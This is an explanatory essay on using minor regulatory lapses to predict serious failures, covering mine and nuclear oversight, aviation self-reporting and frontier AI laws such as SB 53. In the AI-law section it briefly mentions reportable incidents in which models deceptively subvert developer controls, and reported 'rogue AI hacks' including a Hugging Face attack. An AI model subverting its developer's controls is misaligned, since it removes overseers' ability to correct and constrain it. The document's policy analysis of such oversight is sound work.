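Regulators of mines and nuclear plants have long had to decide how many harmless violations justify a closer look at a site. Their experience is useful to AI regulators, who are only starting to write such rules.

### Patterns of violations in mines

MSHA's pattern-of-violations rule, which it failed to apply to Upper Big Branch, is for mines that keep breaking safety standards. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) lists two sets of criteria. A mine meets the simpler set if, within 12 months, inspectors cite it for at least 100 "significant and substantial" violations and issue at least 40 of the stronger kinds of citation and order, such as those for failing to fix a violation on time. The other set requires at least 50 significant and substantial violations, but the mine must also have worse injuries than similar mines and a high rate of strong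 citations per hour of inspection. Dividing by hours keeps a mine from meeting this second set just because inspectors spent more time there.

Once a mine is on notice, inspectors who find another serious violation must order miners out of the affected area until the violation is fixed. A mine can avoid the notice if it already has an approved improvement program that is working. According to MSHA's *Pattern Of Violations (POV) Procedures Summary* (2021), most such programs should aim to halve the rate of serious violations or reduce it to the median for similar mines. A mine that cut its rate from 20 per 100 inspection hours to 10 might avoid a notice, even though a rate of 8 is high enough to meet the violation-rate criterion for one.

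Late reports hardly matter under this rule, because a paperwork lapse counts as serious only if an inspector thinks it reasonably likely to lead to a serious injury. In 1980 MSHA proposed considering violations of the rules on submitting reports and plans, along with nine other factors. It withdrew the proposal in 1985 after complaints that it was complex and vague. The current list in eCFR's *§ 104.2 Pattern criteria* has no item for violations of those rules.

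For decades the rule had almost no effect. *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2010) tracks the 89 mines that MSHA's computer flagged between 2007 and 2009. Managers dropped 10 mines because they lacked the staff to monitor them, and another 11 mostly because the mines had closed or improved. The other 68 got warning letters. District managers recommended sanctions against nine of them, but MSHA enforced none. In six of those cases, this was because government lawyers or a review commission had changed the citations.

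MSHA has since simplified the criteria, and it abolished the warning stage in 2013. It issued its first lasting notice in 2011 and had issued seven by the time The Synergist (2015) reported on the reforms.

The Department of Labor, MSHA's parent department, reported that serious violations fell by 64% and lost-time injuries by 50% at mines that went through the process after 2010. Both declines are relative to each mine's own record in the six months before MSHA acted, so they include any chance return to normal after a bad period. As a rough comparison, eight of the ten mines that managers dropped for lack of staff also reduced their rate of serious violations, though none of the ten got a warning letter at that point. Ten mines are too few to tell how much of the later improvement came from the notices, but probably not all of it did.

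Hardly any mine now meets the criteria. The Department of Labor reported in 2021 that none had met them for the seventh year in a row, and Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026) reported that none of 12,000 mines met them in the latest year. Miners still died in US coal mines in 2021, and the rule identified none of the mines where they died. It is therefore no longer much use as a warning sign, though it may have prevented other deaths by frightening managers into improving.

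### Themes at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, grades each lapse by how much danger it created. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, inspectors' findings are green (very low safety significance), white (low to moderate), yellow (substantial) or red (high). In 2000, this process replaced a system that an NRC commissioner described in 2026 as "inconsistent, overly subjective".

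The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* sets out how the agency responds to findings. A reactor with only green findings gets the standard inspections, and a white finding normally brings an extra one. Three white findings in one area of safety, or one yellow finding, bring even closer oversight. At the highest level of response, the NRC can order a shutdown.

With grades alone, any number of green findings would change nothing. So the NRC also labels findings by contributing cause, such as staff not following procedures. Six findings with the same label within a year make a "cross-cutting theme". If the theme appears in three assessment letters in a row, it becomes a "cross-cutting issue", which the plant must resolve. The NRC checks for these issues twice a year, so the third letter comes about a year after the first.

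This rule applies the common-cause explanation. A mislabelled valve and a skipped test may both be trivial, but if both happened because staff ignored procedures, the next lapse from that cause might be serious. The NRC is stricter about plants where workers are afraid to raise safety concerns, and needs only one finding in 18 months to identify a theme there.

There is little evidence that themes predict serious trouble. An opponent of loosening the process argued in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) that green and white findings can be early signs of larger problems, and called the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts a textbook example. But Pilgrim is one plant, chosen because it got into trouble. A fair test would compare all reactors that had themes with those that did not. Serious failures at American reactors are so rare that researchers would probably have to count something milder, such as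 later yellow findings.

In March 2026, RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* reported that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the best category and the other five were under closer oversight for findings of low significance. That month the NRC voted for changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, reduce its standard inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives improved plant performance as one reason. The commission also approved new criteria for which findings count as more than minor (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

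Fewer inspection hours will probably mean fewer recorded lapses. If findings fell in proportion to the hours, a plant that used to get nine findings with the same label would get five or six, and might no longer reach the threshold for a theme. Its record would look better although nothing at the plant had changed. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its many reforms on safety.

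### Escalation and forgiveness

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a firm does not cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with advice or a warning letter. A few lead to fines, and very few reach the top, where the firm loses its licence.

In this scheme, the regulator responds to a first lapse with a conversation and learns from how the firm reacts. Firms usually fix honest mistakes, so when one ignores a friendly letter, the regulator learns something that the lapse alone did not show. But persuasion works partly because firms know that the regulator can impose harsher penalties. For 32 years, MSHA had a severe sanction that it never managed to enforce, which probably made it harder for its inspectors to persuade firms.

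Aviation regulators sometimes go further and forgive lapses so that people will report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

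The Aviation Safety Reporting System began soon afterwards. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported the violation within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or people with a recent violation on record.

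Reports like these can reveal a confusing chart or a badly designed procedure before it causes a fatal accident. They are much less useful for ranking airlines, because an airline with many reports may have careless pilots or just pilots who report their mistakes more honestly. An overseer who wants to both find hazards and judge airlines needs a separate source of information for the second task, such as inspections.

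### What a follow-up check costs

In the example of 1,000 sites, 208 had a lapse, and 12 of those would later fail. Suppose a follow-up check costs $50,000 and prevents a quarter of the failures at the sites checked.

| Sites checked | Total cost | Failures prevented | Cost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 208 with a lapse | $10.4 million | 3 | $3.5 million |
| 208 chosen at random | $10.4 million | About 1 | $10 million |
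| The 792 without a lapse | $39.6 million | 2 | $19.8 million |
| All 1,000 | $50 million | 5 | $10 million |

Lapses are a useful guide here even though 196 of the 208 checks go to sites that would not have failed. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so if each failure would kill one person, checking the flagged sites is clearly worthwhile. Checking the other sites too would be hard to justify unless failures were considerably worse.

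The result depends heavily on how well lapses predict failure. With a likelihood ratio of 1.35, the figure for high-risk status as a predictor of whether a trucking company later crashed, each prevented failure would cost about $7.5 million. The result also depends on what share of failures the checks prevent. The federal inspections that Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied prevented 9% of serious injuries. If checks prevented only 9% of failures, each prevented failure would cost $9.6 million at flagged sites and $28 million at randomly chosen ones.

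These figures don't include the time sites spend on each check, or the harm if managers neglect something more important while preparing for it. They also depend on sites behaving the same way once they know that lapses lead to inspections.

### When sites know that lapses count

A site under closer scrutiny can make its records look better without making its equipment safer. In December 2010, MSHA announced that the Maple Eagle No. 1 mine in West Virginia had under-reported its injuries, which count toward MSHA's criteria for a warning. An audit found that the mine qualified for a warning after all. MSHA also gives mines an online calculator that compares their records with the criteria. A manager can use it to see that the mine needs to improve, or to see how much worse its record can get before it meets them.

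In the example, if half of the 12 flagged sites that are going to fail learn to hide their lapses and the sound sites carry on as before, the overseer checks 202 sites and prevents 1.5 failures, at $6.7 million per failure prevented. Lapses are then much less useful for choosing which sites to check, but checking flagged sites still costs less per failure prevented than checking at random. If the sound sites also tidy their records, the overseer at least spends less on checks, because fewer sites are flagged.

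Unannounced checks make this kind of tidying harder, and so does comparing records that a site keeps for different purposes, as investigators did with the production reports at Upper Big Branch. An overseer should also check some unflagged sites at random, because otherwise nobody will notice if lapses stop predicting failure.

Punishing lapses can also discourage companies from admitting them. Suppose the fine for a lapse is $1 million whether or not the company reports it, and an overseer would discover a hidden lapse one time in ten. Hiding the lapse then costs $100,000 on average, compared with $1 million for reporting it. A company that cared only about the fine would report the lapse only if doing so reduced the fine by more than 90%, or if concealment carried an additional penalty of more than $9 million. The incentive to keep quiet is strong, although real companies also worry about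 their reputations and about staff talking to journalists.

Forgiving every reported lapse would solve that problem, but a company could then keep reporting the same lapse without fixing it. The aviation system deals with this by protecting only inadvertent mistakes made by people without a recent violation.

A more basic objection is that attention to small lapses distracts from large hazards. Inspectors who spend the morning on missing signatures have less time to look at the pressure vessels. The NRC's grades are a reasonable answer, since a green finding by itself brings no extra inspection. But grading each lapse takes time and expertise. A grade based on the danger already created will also miss lapses that matter mainly for what they reveal about the organization.

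The most important objection for AI is that companies may promise less if overseers count their minor lapses. AI developers mostly write their own rules, so they could reduce their violations by loosening those rules. Mines and reactors have to follow rules that someone else wrote, so a mine can't reduce its violations by rewriting the standard for rock dust.

### AI law at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 made those self-written rules binding. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. The law covers companies that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but only those with revenue above $500 million must have a framework. The maximum fine is the same for a missing document, a late incident report and a skipped safety test, though the amount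 is supposed to reflect how severe the violation is.

Gallagher argues that such fines will not deter the largest companies. When the article appeared, Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

Finding the violations is harder. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, but officials have to trust the companies that the summaries are accurate.

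Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include deaths and injuries from loss of control, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold, though the state later sued OpenAI over it. A law that doesn't require a company to report an actual break-in will collect very few of the near misses that aviation's system is designed to collect.

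New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. Illinois will go further on verification by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find out whether a test took place on time, which outsiders usually can't.

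The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed reporting rules of the four. Companies that sign it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. Their reports must include the root cause and any patterns they have noticed, so the regulator could in principle look for themes as the NRC does. Signatories must also use outside evaluators for a new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That exception could lead to the same sort of argument as Google's rule about a "material increase in performance". Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, far more than in California.

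### The thinner framework

Binding promises can become weaker ones, as in Gallagher's account of Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

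Gallagher's article includes no reply from Anthropic. When the company published the compliance framework in December 2025, it described the older policy as voluntary and said it could go beyond what the law required. Having two documents is sensible, because a company that faces a fine for every departure from a text has good reason to leave out anything experimental, and it might drop some of its ambitions if it had to put them all in the legal document. But this doesn't answer the complaint that the binding document requires too little.

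The obvious remedy is for someone else to set minimum standards. Gallagher reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to do this well, and partly agrees. Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, with the government choosing the outcomes and licensed private bodies competing to develop the methods. Competition could make those bodies more inventive, but it could also make them lenient if developers can choose whichever is easiest to satisfy.

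The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, takes a more favourable view of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026). It supports letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, provided government bodies can verify their claims. It argues that California needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies choices the state still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

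If a state required each framework to name its tests, who runs them and when they must finish, officials could see more lapses. The requirement would also add some trivial rules for companies to break, so officials would need a system, such as the NRC's grades, to separate serious lapses from minor ones.

The cost calculation is also different for AI. In the example with 1,000 sites, lapses help an overseer decide which sites to visit. There are so few leading AI developers that an overseer could check all of them. Even at $5 million each, checking ten would cost $50 million, the same as checking all 1,000 sites. Lapses would then be more useful for deciding what to examine first at each company than for choosing which companies to check.

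### Which lapses deserve a closer look

Relevance to the hazard is the best-supported sign that a minor lapse predicts a serious failure. Truck drivers cited for speeding crashed more often than others, while drivers with a medical-certificate violation crashed less often. Late accounts modestly predicted insolvency, and both concern finances.

Evidence also links repeated lapses to accidents. Trucking companies that exceeded the threshold in more of the safety score's categories had more crashes per vehicle, although past crashes were one of those categories. Repetition is most informative when the lapses are of different kinds or involve different people. Ten citations for the same blocked walkway in a mine may mean only that the walkway is hard to keep clear.

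The evidence is weaker on whether it matters that a company reported a lapse itself. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that American companies that voluntarily disclosed environmental violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Those companies may already have been more conscientious. If so, self-reporting would still help with prediction, but it may not have caused the improvement. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to rare disasters. Hiding a known lapse seems much worse, as at Upper Big Branch, but Tokyo Electric's rivals also hid cracks, and their plants survived the tsunami.

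Investigators mention a company's response to a lapse more than any other feature, but researchers have tested it least. Staff at Upper Big Branch recorded the same belts as needing rock dust shift after shift, and OpenAI let its tests continue after the first signs of trouble, but both examples come from cases that ended badly. Among late filers, 36% of the companies that promised to meet the extended deadline missed it too. Researchers could easily check whether those companies failed more often than the ones that met it.

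A quick improvement is harder to interpret than no improvement. Mines often improved after a bad period whether or not MSHA sent them a letter, and the manufacturers that Fan and colleagues studied fixed what inspectors had cited but then broke other rules. So an overseer who returns to a company after a lapse should check whether it has corrected the cause, not only whether the overdue report has arrived.
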